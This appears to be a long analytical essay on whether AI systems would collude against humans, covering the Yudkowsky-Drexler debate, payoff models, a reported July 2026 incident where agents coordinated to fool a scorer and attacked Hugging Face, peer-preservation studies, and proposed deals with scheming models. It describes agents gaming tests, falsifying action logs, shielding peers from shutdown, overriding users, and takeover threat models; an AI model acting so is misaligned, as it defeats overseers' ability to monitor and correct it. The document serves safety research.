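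If AI systems can merge easily, that also weakens Hanson's hope that a shared legal system will protect people. Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AI systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. He also points out that a system built to let humans correct it or shut it down could hardly merge with one that was not. He regards this as a competitive handicap, but it could help a human-AI coalition, because a monitor that had to remain correctable would be a poor partner for the coding agent. The handicap would still matter if the systems that could merge outgrew the one that couldn't.

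### Whether humans can make a better offer

Yudkowsky argues that humans could not join an agreement among *superintelligences*, AI systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. Each party would need to predict what the others will do, and people could not reason reliably about the systems' code. If they could, he argued in 2022, they would not need to play AI systems off against each other, because they could negotiate with a single system or build one they knew would cooperate.

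This argument is weaker for less capable systems and for simple exchanges. The staff don't need to understand everything about the monitor to reward it for a report they can check. In these cases, the dispute is over whether one AI faction would accept such an offer and report the rest.

Several researchers debated whether AI systems would side with each other in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The post republished a critique by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote in which misaligned AI systems take over. Tom Davidson asked why the AI systems would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. If even one faction of AI systems sided with the humans, it could report all the others. Another commenter suggested that a system with two rivals might prefer a human offer of 80 percent of all future resources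 over a three-way split with those rivals.

Lukas Finnveden supported offering AI systems deals but doubted they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought people were unlikely to offer such large shares credibly, and that giving away most of the future would itself be a serious loss. If the systems were capable enough, people might also be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth. If the monitor and the coding agent accuse each other, the staff need evidence they can understand before they can act on either report.

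Davidson answered that some evidence would be plain, such as a system's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers. Misaligned systems might limit themselves to plots too complicated for another system to explain to people, but that would leave them fewer options. He also thought that a system with modest wants would accept a modest reward. In the same discussion, Ruthenis said that any deal with a superintelligence would be fake, because people could not verify or enforce it and the superintelligence could tamper with any tools it gave them for checking. This gives humans a reason to distrust the deal. Whether AI systems would trust humans to keep their side is a separate problem.

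Even a good offer might not last beyond the first conflict. In a 2022 discussion of Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, Kokotajlo imagined all but one of the AI systems joining the humans to defeat the holdout, and asked whom the winners would turn on next. He expected it to be the humans, because AI systems would be gaining power so quickly that a human partner would eventually be a burden. A faction fighting other AI systems would do better if it did not have to avoid harming people, and it could win human support more easily by lying than by making promises it meant to keep. In the coalition model, though, a weak party can keep its place if the others need it as a counterweight.

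Hanson accepted that AI systems could become powerful but did not see why they would form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared humans to horses, which coordinated too poorly to resist humans. Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, and humans did not begin as members of a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AI systems start out with owners, customers and rivals, and these ties could divide them.

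Kokotajlo answered with an invented history. The island of Atlantis has the technology of ancient Greece, and cliffs protect it from invasion. From 1500 it brings in European workers, traders and engineers, but forbids its own people to learn how European inventions work. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though every European came with permission and in a position of service. The story is a good argument that people could lose control gradually, but a weaker one that the Europeans would act together, since some of them might have kept Atlantean allies against other Europeans.

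### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Drexler

Yudkowsky's general argument is that if twenty AI systems are much smarter than the people supervising them, and all twenty would do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect to make them betray one another. He thinks they would look for a way out of whatever situation people had designed, and might find one that the designers had missed. In one possibility he sketches, each system models a range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

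Drexler replied that this does not prove that collusion is inevitable. He wanted to use very capable AI systems to answer questions, including ones about AI safety, even if nobody could trust any one of the systems. Some would propose answers and others would look for errors or deception. The usual objection was that the systems would all deceive people together, so Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The table pairs these conditions with designs that would produce the ones that make collusion harder.

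| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Designs that make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several systems propose competing answers |
| A plot that survives some defections | A plot that fails if one system defects | Any one of several critics can expose a deception |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Developers reward critics for finding faults |
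| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Each system receives only what its task requires |
| Repeated dealings that everyone can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | A fixed model answers each question without remembering the last |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation | Training omits facts that the task does not require |

Systems that deal with each other repeatedly can punish one that defects from a plot, but a system that makes one decision and forgets it can't punish others or be deterred by the threat of punishment. Narrow communication channels make it harder for systems to agree on a plot, and opposed goals give them less reason to join one. Drexler points out that developers already have practical reasons to choose most of these designs. Competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers, and a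 fixed model gives more consistent results.

A more capable system could overcome some of these obstacles, but Drexler stresses that his argument does not assume limited intelligence. An intelligent system still cannot use a message it never received, and its intelligence may only help it see that a critic would benefit from exposing it. Drexler's design suits question-answering better than work that requires long memories and constant communication. For example, a team of coding agents that shares files for a week meets several of the conditions in the left-hand column.

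One commenter doubted that people could separate systems that work over the internet, and thought that copies of one model would probably collude. Drexler accepted that copies need special treatment. He suggested counting their agreement as a single opinion and using different models as proposers and critics. People could also limit what copies tell each other, deny them a common clock so they can't synchronize their actions, or rerun a saved copy many times to see whether its answers change. He added that trusting a single AI system seems riskier than any of these approaches.

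Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion. A single such arrangement would refute the view that AI systems will always collude, and his claim would still hold if they colluded in other arrangements. He thought researchers had neglected a promising approach because they believed, without proof, that it could never work.

Yudkowsky conceded that among all possible minds, there is surely some set of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, and even some set in which all twenty want what is good for humanity. He doubted that developers could find one of these sets with present training methods before someone built a dangerous system. *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that its list of dangers concerns what people are "not on course to solve in practice in time", and does not claim that the problems are impossible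 in principle. The existence of such sets therefore does not resolve his main worry, but it does refute the argument that every design with several AI systems should be rejected because the systems would "inevitably" collude.

He also conceded that fairly weak systems might be kept from cooperating, and asked what people would do with them before stronger systems arrived, perhaps six months later. Drexler wanted to use them to plan, build and test defences against simulated attacks. Defenders would act first and could gather large resources, so whatever stronger systems later planned might have little effect. Yudkowsky preferred a single system that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about minds. AI systems that spied on each other would have to reason about deception and about other AI systems, which were the skills he most wanted to keep out of them.

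That last objection applies to the monitor. A monitor good enough to catch the coding agent must understand how an AI system might deceive people, and it could use that understanding against the staff. A single narrow system would avoid the problem only if it could do the work people need and nobody else built a more general one.

### Coalitions of partly aligned AI systems

The argument so far mostly assumes that none of the AI systems cares about people, which Cannell thinks is unlikely when there are twenty of them. In the 2022 exchange and again in reply to Ruthenis, he argued that some would be partly aligned, meaning they would share some human goals but get others wrong. These systems would have a natural reason to join each other and humanity. The rest would have no common goal and would form an opposing coalition only because they needed one.

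Suppose one system aims to preserve humans but abolish pleasure, and another aims to preserve humans but increase their pleasure far beyond what they would choose. A compromise might preserve humans and leave pleasure alone. The coalition could then treat people better than either system would alone, because the systems' mistakes would partly cancel out. Cannell adds that partly aligned systems could find partners more easily if AI systems could prove things about their goals to each other.

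In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski noted that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If that training taught every system the same wrong idea of what people want, a compromise among the systems would preserve the mistake rather than cancel it out. Cannell hopes that humanity would survive with some amount of power, depending on how strong the partly aligned systems were, but he does not expect people to remain in charge with AI systems as their servants.

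He compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. He argues that the democracies shared values, while Germany and Japan were allied out of necessity and would have fought each other had they won. But the Soviet Union, which had first cooperated with Germany, did much of the fighting on the Allied side despite its very different values. The war shows that parties with little in common can stay together long enough to defeat an enemy, which is all a coalition of misaligned AI systems would have to do.

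Cannell also described the contest between misaligned systems with long-term ambitions as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses. If he is right, two such systems cannot both gain by cooperating. Yudkowsky endorsed the reply that they can. Suppose control of the future is worth 1 to whichever system gets it and 0 to the other, and people can shut both systems down unless the systems cooperate. Removing the people and then tossing a coin for control is worth 0.5 to each system, while a shutdown is worth 0 to both. In a zero-sum contest, losing to the other system would have to be as bad for each system as winning would be good. The coin toss would then be worth 0, the same as a shutdown, and neither system would have a reason to cooperate.

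Cannell answered that humans are a third contender. If exactly one of the three eventually controls everything, the total is always 1, and a human alliance with one AI system is as natural as an alliance between the two systems. When three parties compete for a fixed prize, any two can still gain at the expense of the third, so a fixed total does not prevent the AI systems from siding with each other. Humans are then one possible partner among others, and the outcome depends on who is stronger and who can trust whom. The total also need not be fixed, because a war could destroy part of what the contenders want, and some systems may value the first half of the universe much more than the second.

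People might try to make two systems true opponents by giving them exactly opposite goals. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more control over an AI system's goals than developers have. Cannell thought reversing a goal would be easy, though he did not think it would make the strategy useful.

### Numbers and similarity

A numerical example illustrates Drexler's conditions. Suppose twenty AI systems consider a plot that fails if any of them reports it. Each expects 0.05 of the gains if the plot succeeds, and people offer a reward worth 0.025 of the gains for a report. If each of the other nineteen independently stays silent with probability 0.95, the chance that they all do is 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Colluding is then worth 0.38 × 0.05, or about 0.019, so a system does better to report. If the other nineteen always make the same choice, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.95, and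 colluding is worth 0.0475, nearly twice the reward.

The number of systems therefore matters less than the number of independent decisions. If the twenty systems were five copies each of four models, and copies of a model always chose alike, each system would depend on only three other decisions, and colluding would be worth about 0.043. If the systems were fully independent and shared the gains equally, colluding would still be the better choice in a group of seventeen, but reporting would be better in groups of eighteen or more.

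Small changes in reliability also matter. If each independent system stayed silent with probability 0.97 instead of 0.95, colluding would be worth 0.028, more than the reward. If the plot could succeed despite one report from the other nineteen, colluding would be worth about 0.038 even at 0.95. Having many participants makes a plot harder only when it needs nearly all of them. By contrast, authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small because a coup needs only some of the members, and a larger circle gives plotters more people to choose from.

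The example treats the 0.95 as fixed, although every system is making the same calculation. Reporting is best for each system if it expects the others to report, but silence is best if it is sure they will stay silent, because colluding is then worth the full 0.05. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the systems' beliefs about one another matter a great deal. A reward slightly above 0.05 for the first system to report would make reporting the better choice for an independent system, even if everyone trusted the plot. The reward would do little against twenty copies that chose alike, because if one reported they all would, and only one could be first.

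The calculation leaves out other factors, some of which would make collusion more attractive and some less. Punishing failed plots would discourage collusion, but much less when the systems act as one. With a penalty of 0.05, colluding with nineteen systems that act as one is still worth 0.045. The assumption of equal shares leaves out the risk that a stronger system will later expel a weaker one, which would make the plot less attractive to the weaker one. The calculation also assumes that people understand the report, act on it in time and deliver the reward.

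## What AI systems have done when they could cooperate with each other

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI began cooperating without permission. Any one of them could have made the plot fail by reporting it to a human, but none did. Until recently, a plot of this kind was only a thought experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

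### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. By one estimate, this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs, which the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that could not find a way to use its assigned weakness left a message asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

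The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they found a way to work out the data they were supposed to capture, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Much of their joint effort went into deceiving this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the data they had worked out.

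Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 gave helping other agents as a reason (an agent could have several). An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely, but the labels suggest that most agents joined to improve their own scores. Their interests coincided because they faced the same obstacle and one agent's pass apparently did not harm the others.

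The agents divided the work much as a company would. One with a large remaining budget took over the notes of another agent, which had the same task and had started the message board. The agent that took over sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Others coordinated the attack, recruited volunteers or maintained shared tools. The agents also agreed on words for claiming, pausing and vetoing a job. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began signing their messages cryptographically, which proved who had written a message but didn't guarantee that the writer would do what it had promised.

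Some agents gave up their own runs for the group. Certain experiments on the scorer required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters approached agents that had little budget left, and pressed those that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Several agents crashed or ended their runs this way. One with a very large budget hesitated because stopping early would forfeit its own chance, but others persuaded it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

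This was less of a sacrifice than it appears, because an agent that expects to fail loses little by helping. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment dropped its own attempt minutes before finishing, when it judged the risk to its score too high. But self-interest does not explain all of the agents' behavior, since they mostly shared their discoveries even when this did not help with their own tasks. They rarely asked for anything in return, and the investigators noticed no free-riding.

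The cooperation was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait, and suspected a colleague of being reckless or malicious. Agents confidently but wrongly predicted when their computers would reset. By 13 July they still had no general way to deceive the scorer.

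Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stayed out because it considered the activity malicious. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and that agent accepted the veto.

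The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some thought it was not their job, others saw no way to do it and did not look for one, and some posted their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. If the 700 attackers had decided independently, the fact that none reported would suggest that each had less than about a 0.4 percent chance of doing so. But about 95 percent of them ran the same internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 700 may represent only a few independent decisions.

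The agents also rarely reasoned about hiding from people. They often looked for ways around automated security checks. About 7 percent falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions.

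The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material behind these findings, even though copies of it had joined the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The agents may therefore have reasoned about deceiving humans more often than the investigators found.

Whether or not the incident counts as collusion, the agents were not choosing between two offers, because no human had asked them what they had seen, given them an obvious way to report it, or promised them anything for reporting. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so some may have taken messages on the board as instructions. They seem to have treated the rules as an obstacle and one another as help, and given little thought to the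 people on the other side. The software company's monitor could fail the company's staff in the same way if it did not see reporting as its job, even if it was not hostile to them and did not want a share of the coding agent's gains.

### Models that protected other models

An AI monitor may spare the system it is checking even when it has been told it must report. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested for this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They had eight leading models act as a critic that either graded another AI system's work or managed the server that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An honest grade would lead to the other system's shutdown. They gave the critic a file or stored memory describing how well the two had worked together, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

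The researchers then counted how often the critic inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied the other system's weights to protect them, or graded honestly only when it believed people were watching. Song said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the other system.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, critics again did more to protect systems they had a good record with, and they skewed their grades somewhat even in favor of systems they had a bad record with. The exact rates are less dependable. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The Berkeley team also got different results when it tested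 Gemini 3 Flash again.

Further training did not remove the tendency in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The rates of the four behaviours totalled 16.3 percentage points after the first training stage the replication tested, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the final version. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, so a developer who tested only for that would have thought the problem was mostly solved, but the rate of behaving honestly only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

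The most useful test for coalitions replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low grade. Across four models, the critics protected the employee and the AI system at rates that did not differ significantly. This counts against the models being loyal to AI systems as such, although a small difference could have gone undetected.

Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) lists two possible explanations for this result. Models may have picked up human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or they may have extended their safety training to treat deleting another system as harm. The second would explain why some Claude models openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. The critics may also have been playing a role, since a trust score of 9.5 next to an order to shut down a colleague reads like the start of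 a story about loyalty.

The replication did rule out simple confusion for at least one model. In 99 percent of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification. But a model role-playing a loyal colleague would probably do the same. When models were allowed to reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected its colleagues more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often, so this test did not settle whether the models were role-playing either.

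The false grade matters more to the staff who depend on the monitor than the reason for it, because a monitor that protected everyone equally would still excuse the coding agent. But this differs from realignment, because the critics gained nothing by protecting the other system and had no agreement with it. If a shared history makes a critic more lenient, the staff should avoid having the monitor work alongside the coding agent it checks.

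### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

AI agents can also fail people while cooperating as their developers intended. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, and each treatment cost $4,000, so catching the required 27 cases would cost $108,000 before any other expense, which is over the $100,000 limit. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers that all ran the same model.

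With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would behave on one task by testing a single agent, or by testing a team only on the other task.

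Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, and these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference. The explanation fitted the news task less well, holding consistently for only one model.

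These agents had no reason to work against the patients and gained nothing from one another's silence. An agent that never ran the whole program just failed to check, but one that saw the missed cases and left them to a colleague acted more like the monitor that lets the backdoor through without comment, although it had not joined another side. Alliance theory is of little help here, because a better reward would not help an agent that already wanted the right result and thought someone else was responsible for it.

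Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. An agent explicitly assigned to report might also have spoken up in July, but it is uncertain, because the agents at OpenAI, unlike these teams, were trying to cheat. The study also covered only Anthropic's models.

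### Agents that serve different people

Agents that work for different people have more reason to compete. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a resource too limited to satisfy everyone, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Across 77 scenarios, they compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users. If AI systems sided with each other regardless of whom they worked for, the teams should have shared fairly easily.

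AI systems mostly did not cooperate when they could. When sharing a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. In teams of sixteen, most agents never acted. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. These interventions usually coincided with better results for the group, so they were not always bad for users overall, but the agents whose jobs were cut could not rely on the other agents.

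In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in 65 to 77 percent of the team runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent also made an unsupported claim about a person. AI judges identified these claims and the missing consent, and the researchers did not compare those judgments with human ones.

Poor communication explains part of this. Agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs and made agents read their messages first, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without this change. In the clinic, by contrast, Opus 5 agents booked more urgent patients successfully when they could not message each other and relied on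 shared notes.

This gives limited support to Hanson's view that ties to different owners and customers could keep AI systems from joining together, because these agents had no opportunity to gain as a group at their users' expense. The agents at OpenAI did have something to gain together, and one agent's success took nothing from the others. That difference may explain the agents' behavior better than any general attitude AI systems have toward each other. It also means that separate owners would not protect people from a plot that benefited all their agents.

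### Looking for coalitions inside the systems

In all these cases, researchers worked out who was cooperating from what the agents wrote and did. But AI systems that expected an inspection might keep their messages and actions harmless until a plot was nearly complete. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) looks instead at internal representations, the patterns of activity inside a neural network. Strong links between the patterns in two agents may show that they belong to the same group even when their behaviour is ambiguous or misleading.

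The researchers study this in simulated environments where agents learn by trial and error. They can put agents into groups and reassign them, so they know which agents belong together and can compare those groups with the ones the agents' internal patterns suggest. Reassignment is especially relevant here because, if the method also worked on language models, it might show the monitor's internal activity becoming more closely tied to the coding agent's before the monitor failed to report anything.

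However, two agents can be linked without colluding. Two copies of a model reading the same file would probably have similar patterns whether or not they were cooperating, and agents working honestly on the same project would be linked too. The staff could treat a new link as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof of collusion. They would also need access to the internals of both systems, which they might not have if another company had built one of them.

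### How a group of AI systems would respond to a human offer

The July incident is the strongest evidence that AI systems can act together. Hundreds of agents with no prior plan organised themselves within hours and kept large projects going for days. The incident is much weaker evidence that they could keep a plot secret from people, because they hardly tried. Similar activity had caused an outage on 4 July, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation before the main message board existed.

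Whether AI systems are inclined to side with each other over humans is harder to establish. An agent can break a human rule to improve its score, or protect a colleague from shutdown, without preferring AI systems to people. A test of that preference would have to make the agent choose between an AI system and a person. The comparison of AI and human colleagues did not do this, because the critic graded either an AI or a human and never had to sacrifice one to save the other.

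The stability of such groups is the least studied question, and the closest work is a theoretical model of prices. Sellers can keep prices high if each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war. Natalie Collina and colleagues (2025) modelled AI agents that sustain high prices in repeated competition, then replaced one of them with a human who sets prices by hand. The human learns by comparing past earnings with what other prices would have earned against rivals' actual prices. That comparison leaves out how rivals would have retaliated, so the threat of a price war does not deter the human. One such human can destabilise the collusion and bring prices down, and several bring them closer to the competitive level.

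The human in this model has leverage because the AI agents cannot keep prices high while a competitor undercuts them. People outside the July message board had no such leverage, since the agents could continue without their cooperation. The human also breaks up the group by competing with it, without persuading any AI agent to change sides, so the model does not predict what the monitor would do if the staff offered it more than the coding agent did.

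A direct experiment would give agents a shared reason to cheat, as in July, but also a working channel to a human and a reward for the first accurate report. Researchers could raise the reward until an agent reported the others, and repeat the test with agents that ran different models. They could also test whether an agent would report again after people withheld the reward for its first report.

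## Deals and legal rights that would keep AI systems on the human side

The reward needed to get an AI system to report the others depends on what the system expects to gain by keeping quiet. A system with almost no chance of taking over might accept a small reward, while one with a good chance would want a large one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) therefore proposes offering misaligned AI systems rewards for their help while they are still too weak to expect to win alone. The paper uses "schemer" to mean a misaligned system that strategically works against its developers and hides it.

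### Paying weak systems before strong ones arrive

In their example, an invented company has handed all its software engineering to an AI system called CoCo-Q by March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to take power but knows it would fail. It does most of its work properly but secretly sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable system that is also misaligned, and this leads to an AI takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented the takeover, because the company would have learned its systems were misaligned before deploying the stronger one.

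Under the deal, CoCo-Q would demonstrate its misalignment, for instance by showing that it can reason without its developers noticing. It would also stop sabotaging safety research, point out security holes, and disclose any signals that its copies use to collude when they monitor each other. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that furthers CoCo-Q's interests. Once the company had checked some of the work, CoCo-Q could spend some of the money on anything harmless. The foundation would invest the rest until the world was stable and investigators with better tools could tell whether CoCo-Q had kept the deal.

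The Redwood Research proposal covers systems that have no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future and that expect newer systems to replace them. Such a system benefits from keeping quiet only if a later system takes over and then does something for it. But the later system may have different goals, and the two cannot agree on terms because the later one does not exist yet. CoCo-Q could try to train its successor to share its goals, but its developers failed at a similar task even though they did not have to work in secret. The three researchers compare its position to that of someone who considers betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will reward them, a gamble with a mixed record. Humans can negotiate now, which gives them an advantage unless the rival is already running, as the coding agent is in the three-party case.

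A deal of this kind can benefit both sides even if the early system wants as many resources as possible. Suppose a later system has a 40 percent chance of taking over, and the early system's help would reduce this to 20 percent. Without the deal, humans can expect to control 60 percent of the future. If they give the early system 2 percent of what they keep, they can expect 98 percent of 80 percent, or about 78 percent. The early system can expect 2 percent of 80 percent, or 1.6 percent, if it trusts them completely. That is more than the 1 percent it would expect from a 1 percent chance of taking everything.

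The offer might also encourage the conduct it is supposed to expose. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), a model that learns it can earn $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming might start to scheme and save the proof. A company could pay only for scheming that predates the offer, if it could date the evidence. The law professor Peter Salib raises a different doubt in the same article. A system that admits to scheming gives its developers a reason to modify it or withdraw it from use, so even a deal that humans honour may be bad for the system.

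### What the AI would accept

Suppose an AI system that tried to take over would have a 0.05 probability of success. It would control everything if it succeeded and get nothing if it failed. Humans offer it 2 percent of all resources if it helps them instead, and it thinks they will pay with probability 0.5. That 0.5 has to account for both the chance that humans will still be in control when the payment is due and the chance that they will then keep their word.

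If the system values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much to it, attempting a takeover is worth 0.05 and the deal is worth 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, so it refuses the deal. If the value it gets rises with the square root of its resources, 2 percent of them is worth √0.02, or about 0.14, on a scale where having all of them is worth 1. The deal is then worth about 0.07, which is more than 0.05, so it accepts. A system that wanted as many paper clips as possible would value resources linearly. One that wanted mainly to go on running and to work on problems it liked would be closer to the square-root case, because a small share would satisfy most of its wants.

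The table shows the share at which each kind of system would be indifferent between the deal and a takeover attempt.

| Chance of taking over | Linear, half trusts humans | Linear, fully trusts humans | Square root, half trusts humans | Square root, fully trusts humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 30% | 36% | 9% |
| 0.6 | No share is enough | 60% | No share is enough | 36% |

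When a system's trust that humans will keep their promise halves, the smallest offer it will accept doubles if it is the linear system and quadruples if it is the square-root system. The square-root system that accepted 2 percent would refuse it if it put the chance of humans keeping their promise below about 0.35. Humans can offer more to compensate for low credibility, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly high offer may itself be hard to believe. No offer is enough once a system's chance of taking over is higher than the chance that humans will keep their promise, because even a promise of everything is then worth less to it than an attempt.

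A deal can therefore stop working even if no one has cheated. The square-root system would want to leave its 2 percent deal once its chance of taking over passed 0.07, and at 0.3 it would need 36 percent to stay. It could promise in advance to keep to the old terms, but like any rising power, it would have reason to break that promise once it grew stronger.

Another AI system could also outbid the humans. Suppose it proposes a joint takeover with a 0.3 probability of success, followed by an equal split, and the first system gives both this promise and the humans' promise a 0.5 probability of being kept. The square-root system would value the plot at 0.3 × 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.106, compared with 0.07 for the humans' offer. To keep the system, humans would have to raise their offer above 4.5 percent or persuade it that they will pay the 2 percent with probability above 0.75. A linear system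 would value the plot at 0.075 and need an offer above 15 percent. But the original 2 percent would be enough if the square-root system thought its partner had less than a one-third chance of sharing the winnings, so distrust among AI systems can help humans as much as their own credibility does.

### Why an AI system might not believe the offer

An AI system has reason to expect that people will not pay once the danger has passed, and it may also doubt that the offer is real. Developers control much of what it sees and remembers, can train it to believe false things, and routinely test it on invented scenarios. An offer of money for a confession looks much like one of those tests, and a system that confessed in a test might be retrained instead of paid. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AI systems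 into revealing misalignment, and that she expects the systems to be wary.

Even opening negotiations is risky for a misaligned system, because its interest in a deal could reveal that it is misaligned. To reduce this risk, developers could ask every system to bargain as if it were misaligned. Aligned and misaligned systems would then sound alike until one accepted a deal.

It is also unclear who the other party is. A copy of a model that accepts an offer in one conversation normally has no memory of it afterwards, and neither do the other copies. Redwood Research suggests letting the copy write a summary for developers to place at the start of later tasks, or training the model on documents about the deal. But developers can use the same kind of training to plant false beliefs, so a model that remembered a deal from training would have reason to doubt that the deal was real.

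Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, offered Claude 3 Opus a small deal to test whether it would stop lying to experimenters about tasks it objected to if it had a legitimate way to object. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, Transformer reports, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The result supports giving models a way to object, but provides little evidence that paying them changes their behaviour.

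### Honesty, trustees and quick payment

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes limiting when people may lie to AI systems, so that human offers are easier to believe. AI companies would never deceive a model about a deal or put it in a fake situation that closely resembles one. They would also choose a string of text, always be honest when it appears, and filter it out of messages from ordinary users. They would compensate any model that was left worse off by helping people, especially if it had been working from false information. They would store the model and records of what it did so that far more capable AI systems could later work out what it was owed.

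Companies could keep most of their safety tests under this policy. They could still give models false instructions for making weapons, mislead them about security measures, and tempt them with fake chances to seize power. But they would have to give up fake offers of payment, a convenient way to study how models respond to deals.

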